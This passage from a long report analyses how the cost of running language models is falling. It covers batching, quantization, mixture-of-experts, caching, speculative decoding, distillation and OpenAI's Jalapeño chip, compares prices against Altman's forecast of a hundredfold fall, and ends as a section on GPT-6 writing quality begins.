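The 4-cent figure is idealized. Erdil also built a fuller cost model that includes the time chips spend exchanging results. For a similar 70-billion-parameter model, it estimates $0.37 per million tokens, with seven chips serving 109 requests at once. Part of the extra cost comes from higher speed, since each user gets 99 tokens a second, about twice as many as in the simple example.

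Batches also help less with long conversations. For every token it reads, a model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which it reads back each time it writes a new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so users can't share the cost of reading it. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens of text, these reads alone cost about $6 per million output tokens, however many people use the chips. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token, which makes long texts roughly six times cheaper to handle.

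Memory traffic also helps explain why output costs more than input. A chip can process a whole question in parallel, reading the parameters once for many tokens, but it has to write the answer one token at a time.

### Fewer bits and partly used models

If reading parameters is the bottleneck, storing each one in fewer bits, known as quantization, saves time and money. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit parameters, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit. Each reduction in bits also makes the answers faster.

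Large models probably already use most of this saving. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* describes users' experiments with a version that the company Unsloth compressed to 594 gigabytes, or less than 2 bits per parameter. The compressed version reportedly keeps only about 79% of the accuracy.

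Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, can work with parameters of about 3 bits. The chip stores a table of eight values for each block of 512 parameters, and each parameter is a 3-bit number indicating one of the eight (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*). Including the tables, this takes 3.125 bits per parameter. Going from 4.5 bits to 3.125 would reduce memory traffic by a factor of about 1.4, if the model stayed accurate enough.

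A model can also use only some of its parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called "experts". Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from the company Thinking Machines, has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, about 4%.

The arithmetic falls almost in proportion, but the memory traffic does not, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, a batch of b tokens needs on average a fraction

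1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of them. For a model that uses a twentieth of its experts at a time, that is 5% for one token, 40% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The chips then have to read almost the whole model anyway, so a company needs very large batches to get the full saving.

Sparse models are still good value at scale. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens a second. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, costs $1.31 and runs at about half the speed.

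OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.2's design. Its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) mentions dividing work among "the model's sub-networks", which suggests that GPT-5.6 is a mixture of experts. If GPT-5.2 was one too, OpenAI had already made this saving, though it could save more by using a smaller share of the model for each token.

### Reusing work on repeated text

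An AI agent repeatedly sends the model much of the same text. Codex, for example, might read some code, search old reports, edit a file and run tests. Each step can require a new request that contains the instructions, the list of tools and everything that has happened so far. Prompt caching keeps the results of processing this text, so the system only processes what is new.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of text, makes 30 requests and adds 1,000 tokens after each of the first 29. It sends 735,000 input tokens in total, but only 39,000 of them are new. At GPT-5.2's list price, the input costs $1.29 without caching. With the 90% discount on reused input, it costs 19 cents, about 85% less.

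The saving requires the beginning of the text to stay exactly the same, because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If a program puts the current time in the first line, the system has to process everything after it again. OpenAI therefore has Codex add new material only at the end and list the tools in a fixed order. Codex also shortens the text by loading some tool descriptions only when needed and normally limiting a tool's output to 10,000 tokens.

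OpenAI gives no figure for how much caching has saved. GPT-5.2's price already included the caching discount, so only further improvements would count toward Altman's factor of 100. OpenAI attributed its September price cuts to better caching and other improvements in running the models, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50% or more*.

### Drafting with a small model

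Speculative decoding lets a large model write an answer faster. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The check is fast because the chip reads the large model's parameters only once for the whole draft.

For example, a customer asks a shop about a parcel. After the words "Your parcel", the small model drafts "will arrive on Monday". The large model accepts "will arrive on" but rejects "Monday" and writes "Tuesday". If each word is one token, the large model has produced four tokens in one pass instead of four passes.

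The system accepts each drafted token with probability

min(1, p/q),

where p is the probability the large model gives the token and q is the probability the small model gives it. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The result has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone, so this method doesn't trade quality for cost.

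If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft is γ tokens long, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α).

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four drafted tokens, each round produces about 2.95 tokens on average. If the large model takes 20 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1 millisecond per token, a round takes 24 milliseconds, or about 8 milliseconds per token, compared with 20 without drafting.

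Estimates of how much money this saves vary widely. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, say it makes tokens about three to five times cheaper. In Erdil's calculation for Llama 3 70B, the cost falls only from $0.52 to $0.51 per million tokens, but the speed rises from 69 to 95 tokens a second. Erdil assumes the provider chooses the combination of speed and price that customers value most, and in this case almost the whole gain goes into speed. A provider that kept the speed fixed could save more. The gain is smaller when large batches already keep the chip busy with arithmetic.

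### Smaller models and shorter reasoning

Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one. The developer has the large model answer many requests, then trains the small model to reproduce the answers or the probabilities the large model gave to possible tokens. These training examples would be expensive to collect otherwise, and the small model costs less to run per token.

Inkling-Small gives an idea of the possible saving, though Latent Space doesn't say whether Thinking Machines distilled it. It is about a quarter of the size of the original Inkling and scores within a point of it on Artificial Analysis's index, but it is weaker on some agent tasks and on factual knowledge. Denain had warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to perform better on tests than in other uses.

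OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Luna at launch for a fifth of Sol's price, but it hasn't said whether it distilled Luna from a larger model.

Shorter reasoning saves money with a model of any size. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 to succeed at tasks and to do them more directly. In a guide for developers, OpenAI quotes Izzy Miller of the data company Hex, who got the best results from GPT-5.6 at low reasoning effort because it "didn't chase bad leads". OpenAI chose this example, but developers can easily repeat the test.

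The software around a model also affects how many tokens it uses. OpenAI reports that better handling of earlier reasoning and context, without any change to the model, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth as many output tokens. These puzzles take many steps, so a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to repeat a lot of work. The savings would be much smaller on a single question.

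A model that does less work is more efficient only if its answers are just as good, which is hard to judge from outside. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) put the reduction for Astra at 22% in *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*. But micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a blog post based on head-to-head contests between models, found that both GPT-6.2 models reasoned far less than their opponents. The blogger suspected that OpenAI had tuned them to save money and linked this to their poor reception, but the contests can't show OpenAI's intentions.

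### What GPT-5.6 Sol did and what engineers did

In July 2026, OpenAI said it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the software that runs its models. OpenAI says Sol analyzed real traffic to find overloaded and underused computers, tested new ways of distributing requests, and rewrote kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. According to OpenAI, this work and Sol's other kernel improvements cut the total cost of serving its models by 20%.

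Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the small model that drafts text for it. It varied the model's size and structure, started training runs, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The better drafts raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

OpenAI's later accounts give people more of the credit. The first post says Sol rewrote the kernels "autonomously". A day later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) described the same work as taking place "within a human-led process" and said it had "helped reduce" costs. *From Capability to Utility*, an OpenAI newsletter, says Sol "helped OpenAI engineers" and that its work contributed to the 20% alongside "broader engineering advances".

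These accounts are compatible if engineers chose the problems and decided what to deploy, while Sol wrote and tested much of the code. Engineers had also trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in two of OpenAI's own programming languages, and the company had invested in tools for checking the results. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with what its engineers would have achieved without Sol, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 20% is due to the model.

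A 20% cut in cost is a factor of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the 15% gain is separate. If it is, the two together give a factor of 1.25 × 1.15, or about 1.44, and it would take 13 rounds of that size to reach a factor of 100. OpenAI also says that better distribution of requests "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no number.

### OpenAI's own chip

New chips can lower the cost of every token without any change to the model. OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June. OpenAI designed it specifically for running language models rather than training new ones. Broadcom turned the design into working silicon and supplied the networking technology, and Celestica helped build the boards and racks.

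OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports tests on three open-weight models. At peak output, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and returned complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. OpenAI calculated work per watt from the chips' official power ratings.

OpenAI cares about work per watt because the electricity supply limits how many chips a data center can run, but work per dollar also depends on the price of the chips. Shan and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin the fairer comparison, and found that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. Jalapeño was tested without speculative decoding, so its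 cost could fall further. The tests used single questions of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are easier to handle than an agent's long sessions.

AI helped design and program the chip. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of two kinds of arithmetic unit by 8% and 10%. The first kernels needed close human involvement, but an internal version of Codex later wrote kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. OpenAI says the design took nine months, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to the finished design.

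OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will probably come too late to contribute much to the cost reduction Altman forecast. In September, Friar wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that OpenAI planned to start using it by the end of the year, alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and others. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. According to Shan and colleagues, most of the planned production falls at the end of 2027, which is Altman's deadline.

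OpenAI wants its own chips to supply 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center* describes negotiations over about 300 megawatts, or 3% of that goal.

Nvidia's chips are likely to matter more before the deadline. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that output tokens cost about 1.5 times as much on GB200 as on Rubin at ordinary speeds, and 3 times as much at high speeds. They based this on early figures from the cloud company CoreWeave, which they had not verified.

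### Why cheap answers and fast answers conflict

Smaller batches make answers faster because the chips do less arithmetic and read fewer conversations from memory at each step. But fewer users then share the cost of reading the parameters.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* gives the figures below for what a large operator that owns its chips would pay per million tokens, counting input and output together.

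| Tokens per second for each user | Users served at once, H100 | Cost, H100 | Cost, GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | about 95 | $0.59 | $0.082 |
| 77 | about 31 | $1.45 | $0.091 |
| 100 | about 16 | $2.18 | $0.11 |

On the H100, delivering answers nearly twice as fast costs 3.7 times as much. On the newer GB200 system, which links 72 chips closely together, the same increase in speed adds only about a third to the cost. Better hardware therefore eases the trade-off between speed and cost at these speeds, though the trade-off returns at higher ones.

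Customers may prefer speed even when it is expensive. Erdil found that 2024 speeds and prices fit his model best if a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed. A customer with those preferences would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. The estimate is rough, but it explains why providers don't just run the largest and cheapest batches.

In July 2026, OpenAI divided its gains between lower prices and faster answers. It cut the prices of Luna and Terra but left Sol's unchanged, and introduced a Fast mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. Any gain used for faster answers can't also go toward the lower price that Altman forecast.

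### How the savings could multiply to 100

The table shows one combination of savings that, if they are independent, would together make running a model 100 times cheaper than running GPT-5.2 in January 2026. It assumes that OpenAI already ran GPT-5.2 on chips like the GB200. The factors are illustrative guesses, not a forecast.

| Source of the saving | Assumed factor | Evidence for a factor of this size |
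|---|---|---|
| Smaller model of equal ability | 6 | Inkling-Small nearly matches a model four times its size |
| Fewer tokens per task | 3 | 22% fewer with GPT-6.2 Astra, a sixth as many on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Newer chips | 2 | Rubin is 1.5 to 3 times cheaper than GB200 |
| Better serving software and drafting | 1.44 | OpenAI's two gains from July 2026, if separate |
| Fewer bits per parameter | 1.4 | From 4.5 bits to 3.125 |
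| More reuse of repeated text | 1.4 | No published figure |

6 × 3 × 2 × 1.44 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 102.

The table leaves out serving many users together, which gave the largest saving in the single-chip example, because a company with a billion users can already fill its batches. Much of the gain from quantization, sparse models, caching and speculative decoding also came before the forecast. These methods can still improve, but probably by tens of percent at a time.

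In this example, smaller models and shorter reasoning cut the cost by a factor of 18, and everything else combined cuts it by a factor of less than 6. If that is roughly right, the forecast depends mostly on whether OpenAI can train a small model to do GPT-5.2's work, and less on how efficiently it runs the model. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that better algorithms accounted for more of the savings in earlier years than cheaper hardware did.

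If each of the six factors were a fifth smaller, their product would fall to about 27. A gain in one factor can also reduce another. OpenAI says that Luna and Terra can often match GPT-5.4 when they are given more computing power to reason, so a small model may need extra tokens to replace a large one. If a model a sixth of the size needed twice as many tokens for the same answer, the saving from its size would fall from sixfold to threefold.

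## What GPT-5.2-level ability costs in December 2026

By early December 2026, developers could buy roughly GPT-5.2's ability for about a twenty-fifth of its list price and finish the same work for about a twentieth of the cost. Altman's forecast of a hundredfold fall did not require that much so soon. Of the 704 days between the town hall and his deadline, 314 had passed by 6 December, so a steady fall would have reached a factor of

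100^(314/704) ≈ 7.8.

At that point on the path, GPT-5.2's prices of $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens would fall to 22 cents and $1.79. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents and 50 cents. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from China, costs 14 cents and 28 cents. Both are well below the path, so the interim result depends mainly on whether they match GPT-5.2.

### Cheap models that match GPT-5.2

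Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index offers the widest comparison, but the firm changed it several times in 2026. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 in January with 50 points at its highest reasoning level, The Decoder reported. Version 4.1 followed in June and gave more weight to agent work. LLMBase's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, which republishes the firm's data, listed the model's score as 42.2 by July. The score fell because the test had become harder, so scores are comparable only within a version.

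On 31 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave an updated V4 Flash, called 0731, a score of 50 on version 4.1. The two models' results on individual tests are much closer than their totals:

| Test | GPT-5.2, highest reasoning level | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | 42 | 50 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.3% | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.4% | 37% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 52.1% | 50% |
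| AA-LCR (questions about long documents) | 72.7% | 66% |

With the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1, these four tests together would put V4 Flash about a third of a point behind GPT-5.2. V4 Flash's eight-point overall lead must therefore come from the rest of the index, which mostly measures agent work. A developer who needs a model for long contracts could reasonably say that V4 Flash does not match GPT-5.2.

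The earlier V4 Flash, from April, had scored 90% on GPQA at the same price. Judged by that test alone, GPT-5.2-level ability had become far cheaper within three months of the forecast. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA in September because the best models were scoring close to the maximum.

For professional work, the closest evidence is GDPval-AA, the firm's adaptation of OpenAI's GDPval. It uses AI models as judges and sets human performance at 1,000 points. V4 Flash 0731 scored 1,559, slightly above GPT-5.5's 1,531 in June. Since GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-5.2 on the general index, V4 Flash probably matches GPT-5.2 here too. But human experts judged OpenAI's original test, and they might rank the models differently.

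The evidence on software is weaker. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which the index doesn't include. V4 Flash 0731 scored 79% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which models work through a computer's command line, but GPT-5.2's 47.0% comes from an older version of the test with different tasks.

The evidence that OpenAI's own cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, reaches GPT-5.2's level is less direct. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 51 on version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), but Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.2 by the time GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September. Franzen reported that GPT-6 Luna improved on its predecessor's benchmark results, but Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) said that the one independent measurement at launch showed a slight decline. A slight decline from 51 would still leave GPT-6 Luna well above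 42.

Both models score above GPT-5.2's level, so the price of that level may be lower than theirs. Luna, for instance, might still reach 42 at a reasoning level that uses fewer tokens.

Small models have also reached this level. In August, Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna at the time. Artificial Analysis was able to run it on an Nvidia laptop.

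Open weights don't guarantee a low price, however. Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K3 scored 57 in July and cost $3 for input and $15 for output, both more than GPT-5.2.

### The factor by token

The table uses Epoch AI's weighting of three parts input to one part output, which gives GPT-5.2 a combined price of $4.81 per million tokens.

| Model | Index 4.1 | Input and output price | Combined price | Times cheaper than GPT-5.2 |
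|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | $1.75 and $14 | $4.81 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $3 and $15 | $6.00 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the July cut | 51 | $0.20 and $1.20 | $0.45 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | about 50, inferred | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.20 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 50 | $0.14 and $0.28 | $0.175 | 27 |

How much a customer saves depends on their mix of new input, reused input and output. V4 Flash's input is 12.5 times cheaper than GPT-5.2's, and its output is 50 times cheaper. For input reused from an earlier request, DeepSeek charges 0.28 cents per million tokens, about 62 times less than the 17.5 cents OpenAI charged with GPT-5.2. The saving is therefore larger than the table suggests for an agent that keeps sending the same long text. With GPT-6 Luna, new and reused input are both 17.5 times cheaper than with GPT-5.2, and output is 28 times cheaper.

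Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models, already offers V4 Flash 0731 at 5 cents for input and 9 cents for output if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. The output price is 156 times lower than GPT-5.2's, but the input price is only 35 times lower, and GPT-5.2's prices are for its ordinary service, without the delay. For immediate answers Doubleword charges 9 and 18 cents, which is 43 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 for input and output combined. Doubleword lists the model's SciCode score as 42%, while Artificial Analysis measured 50%. Doubleword may have copied the older version's score, but a buyer would want to check.

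### The factor by task

Cheap models often need more tokens to do the same work, which reduces the saving. In January, running GPT-5.2 on all of index version 4.0 cost $2,322. At $14 per million output tokens, it could have used at most 166 million. The April V4 Flash used 240 million, at least 45% more.

Even so, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that the whole test cost only $113 with V4 Flash. That is about 21 times less than with GPT-5.2. The April model scored 40 points on version 4.1, just short of GPT-5.2's level. The July update kept the same prices and used 12% fewer output tokens on the index, so it would probably have completed the January test for about $100, or about 23 times less than GPT-5.2.

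GPT-6 Luna's cost can be estimated from its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis found that V4 Flash 0731 cost about 60% less per task than GPT-5.6 Luna did after its price cut, so running the January test on GPT-5.6 Luna would have cost about $250. GPT-6 Luna costs half as much for input and slightly less than half as much for output. If it uses as many tokens as its predecessor, it is around 20 times cheaper than GPT-5.2.

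These are rough estimates. The January and April totals don't seem to include discounts for reused input, which Artificial Analysis began reporting in June, but the comparison between V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna does. Part of V4 Flash's advantage in that comparison comes from DeepSeek's unusually large discount, so Luna's factor may be somewhat higher than 20.

News reports sometimes confuse the average cost of one task with the cost of a whole test. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gave about three cents as the cost of V4 Flash's "full benchmark suite", but that is the average for one of the suite's thousands of tasks. Dividing $2,322 by three cents would therefore give a misleading factor of about 77,000.

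The cheapest seller's price is also a poor guide to what most customers pay. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same index score as V4 Flash 0731 in July but cost 50 cents per task, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. V4 Flash cost about 2 cents at DeepSeek. A company that had built its product on Google's model, or wouldn't send its data to China, might have benefited very little from the drop in prices.

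### The price cuts of summer 2026

OpenAI's prices for this level of ability fell almost entirely within two months. On 30 July, the company cut GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20, and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, from $2.50 and $15 to $2 and $12. In September, GPT-6 Luna halved the price again. The table compares Luna's combined price with a steady path to a factor of 100:

| Date | Model on sale | Times cheaper than GPT-5.2 | Steady path |
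|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, at its launch price | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 4.8 |
| 6 December | GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 7.8 |

Luna was behind the path in early July, but one day's announcement then put it far ahead. Anyone extrapolating from the launch price would have expected the forecast to fail. It would be just as risky to extrapolate from September and expect the price to keep falling quickly, since it did not change in the next eleven weeks.

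OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency. The savings it published figures for amount to a factor of 1.44 at most, but Luna's price fell by a factor of five. OpenAI may have made other savings that it did not quantify, or Luna may have been expensive at launch. Competition probably contributed too. DeepSeek was already selling the April V4 Flash at 14 and 28 cents, and Google had released two cheaper Flash models the week before. If OpenAI gave up profit to match them, it can't do so again on the same scale.

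### Latent Space's 13-fold estimate

After the July price cut, Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that the cost of GPT-5.4's intelligence had fallen by a factor of 13 in four months, a figure that was widely shared. The calculation came from a user called Nicdunz, who noticed that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning level and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 for input and $15 for output. Dividing those prices by Luna's new ones gives 12.5 in both cases, which Latent Space rounded up to 13.

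The figure compares list prices, so it would be misleading if Luna used far more tokens than GPT-5.4. That seems unlikely. Before the price cut, Luna's list price was a fifth of GPT-5.5's, and its average cost per task was $0.21, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore cost 4.7 times as much per task rather than 5 times, which implies that Luna used only about 6% more tokens. A direct comparison with GPT-5.4 would be better evidence.

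Latent Space then converted the fall into a yearly rate of about 2,000 times, and this number is much less reliable. It is close to 13 multiplied by itself three times, for the three four-month periods in a year. But OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, and 147 days passed before the cut, which is nearly five months. With the exact dates and a factor of 12.5, the yearly rate is

12.5^(365/147) ≈ 530.

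Changing four months to five therefore cuts the annual rate by almost three quarters. Neither rate is a sensible basis for a prediction, because a fivefold price cut on the last day of the period accounts for most of the fall. A comparison on 29 July would have shown Luna to be 2.5 times cheaper than GPT-5.4, which is equivalent to a factor of about 10 a year.

Latent Space itself advised readers to discount the yearly rate, because companies train their models for public tests to some extent. The same caution applies to the factors of 20 to 27 for GPT-5.2, because V4 Flash and Luna both came out long after the tests used on GPT-5.2.

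### Altman's thousandfold claim

Altman had made a much larger claim in March, at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington. In Rev's transcript, he says getting "the same answer to a hard problem" had become about 1,000 times cheaper between o1 and GPT-5.4. He put the period at 16 months but said he might be "a little bit wrong on the timeline". He gave the figure as a reason to hope that models could become much more efficient while the industry waited for new power plants.

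Lower list prices explain very little of a 1,000-fold fall in cost. o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.4 cost a sixth as much for input and a quarter as much for output. For the cost of output to fall 1,000-fold, GPT-5.4 would also have to solve the problem with 250 times fewer tokens. If o1 had reasoned for 50,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 could use only 200 for both its reasoning and its answer.

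The claim becomes more plausible if it counts failed attempts. Suppose o1 solves a problem once in 100 attempts and GPT-5.4 solves it nine times out of ten. The average number of attempts falls from 100 to 1.1, a factor of 90. Combined with four times cheaper tokens and about 2.8 times fewer of them per attempt, that makes

90 × 4 × 2.8 ≈ 1,000.

Altman may well have had such a problem in mind, but the factor then depends on choosing a problem that o1 could barely solve. For a problem that o1 solved half the time, better reliability could contribute at most a factor of two. He may also have meant OpenAI's own costs rather than its prices. In the transcript, he doesn't name a problem or say how he calculated the factor.

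If the claimed 1,000-fold fall in 16 months were a general rule, the cost of a fixed level of ability would fall 100-fold in two thirds of that time, or about 10.7 months. GPT-5.2's level would then have become 100 times cheaper by the middle of December 2026. It actually became about 20 to 27 times cheaper, so the thousandfold fall was not typical of what customers pay.

At the same event, Altman said that China led in running two-generation-old models cheaply. V4 Flash's price is consistent with that, although GPT-6 Luna's was almost as low by September.

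### The newest models became more expensive

While GPT-5.2's level became cheaper, OpenAI repeatedly raised the list price of its best standard model.

| Model | Released | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (preview) | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
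| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model in this series to cost less than its predecessor. It is 20% cheaper, but still costs 4.6 times as much as GPT-5.2 for input and 2.9 times as much for output. The saving is larger for agents because OpenAI also cut the price of reused input from $1 to 40 cents per million tokens. In the earlier example of an agent that sends 735,000 input tokens, of which 39,000 are new, the input costs $1.18 with GPT-6 Astra and 67 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, including the 25% surcharge for storing new text.

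OpenAI argued that GPT-6 Astra's higher token price was misleading because the model needed fewer tokens and retries. Independent measurements partly support this. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 60% more per index task, at $3.26. On the firm's coding index, Astra used a third of Sol's tokens and cost about 15% more per task.

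Sol was on promotion at $4 and $20 when the firm made that comparison. At Sol's launch price, Astra's tasks would have cost only about 7% to 28% more. Customers who moved from Sol to Astra in September paid noticeably more, partly because Sol had become cheaper over the summer.

Using fewer tokens can also mean doing less work. On GDPval-AA, Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and was rated about 45 points lower.

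For roughly the price of GPT-5.2, which had been OpenAI's best standard model at the start of the year, a developer could use GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10. GPT-6.2 Sol was much better than GPT-5.2, though it was not OpenAI's best model. GPT-6 Sol had cost the same in September. According to OpenAI in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), GPT-6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on a test of office work across 47 software tools at 9% of the cost per task.

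### Why bills can grow while prices fall

A customer's bill depends on the price of a given level of ability, which model they choose and how much they use it. Suppose that in January a company paid $1,400 a month for 100 million output tokens from GPT-5.2. By December it uses five times as many tokens because it has started running agents. It gets 90% of them from GPT-6 Luna and the other 10%, for the hardest work, from GPT-6.2 Astra.

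| | Output tokens a month | Price per million | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, GPT-5.2 | 100 million | $14 | $1,400 |
| December, GPT-6 Luna | 450 million | $0.50 | $225 |
| December, GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 million | $40 | $2,000 |
| December, total | 500 million | | $2,225 |

The company's bill has risen by 59% since January, although nine tenths of its tokens now cost 28 times less. Nearly all the money goes to the tenth of the work that needs the best model. Even if Luna were free, the company would pay more than it did in January.

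The growth in use is plausible. OpenAI said in July that its coding agent, Codex, accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens its staff used for work each week.

Faster responses can also cost more. OpenAI sells an Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard price and plans to raise this to six times in March 2027. Output would then cost $240 per million tokens, 17 times GPT-5.2's list price.

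None of this counts against Altman's forecast, which was about a fixed level of ability. But a finance director who read that AI would become 100 times cheaper and cut the budget to match would have made a serious mistake.

### What would settle the forecast

From a factor of 20, the cost of a task has to fall another five times by the end of 2027. With 390 days left, that requires a yearly factor of

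5^(365/390) ≈ 4.5.

This is slightly below the range of 5 to 10 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for whole test runs. At five times a year, the total would reach about 112 by the deadline. So the forecast is more likely than not to come true for at least one seller, if the small models' scores reflect real ability and sellers didn't make the 2026 price cuts mostly by giving up profit.

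By the strictest standard, success would require OpenAI to offer a model at ordinary speed for a hundredth of GPT-5.2's list price, for both input and output. The model would have to match GPT-5.2 running at its highest reasoning level on every major kind of work, including long documents, without using more tokens. To reach that price, GPT-6 Luna's input price would have to fall by a factor of almost 6 and its output price by a factor of 3.6.

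A more reasonable standard is the cost of finished work from any seller. By that standard, running all of version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index would have to cost about $23, a hundredth of $2,322. To reach that, V4 Flash 0731 would need to become about four times cheaper to run.

Someone would have to run that old test again, because the index keeps changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.1 in September, partly to stop companies from training for the test, and raised the share of private questions to 40%. By November it was using version 5. The fairest check at the end of 2027 would be to give GPT-5.2 and the cheap model the same new, unpublished tasks, if OpenAI still offers GPT-5.2 then. A model that matched GPT-5.2 on GPQA but failed on those tasks would not fulfil the forecast.

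If the cheapest model that passes is only 65 times cheaper, Altman's number will be wrong, but prices will still have fallen by a factor of 8.7 a year, within the range researchers had measured before he spoke. If it is less than about 22 times cheaper, prices will have fallen by less than a factor of five a year, and his prediction will clearly have failed. The price already appears to be near that level, so this would happen only if prices almost stopped falling or better tests showed that today's cheap models never matched GPT-5.2.

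## Writing in GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, September to December 2026

While GPT-5.2's level of ability was getting cheaper, OpenAI's newest models drew a complaint much like the one Altman had accepted in January. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. Early users of GPT-6.2 admired its work on hard technical problems, but many said it explained itself badly and misread what they wanted.

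### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said little about writing when it launched GPT-5.2, but in *GPT-6 Astra* it promises clear documents that follow a customer's templates and match their writing style. OpenAI says it trained the model to include only the background that matters to the task. If a request is ambiguous, Astra should ask a question when the answer could change the result, and otherwise make a sensible assumption.

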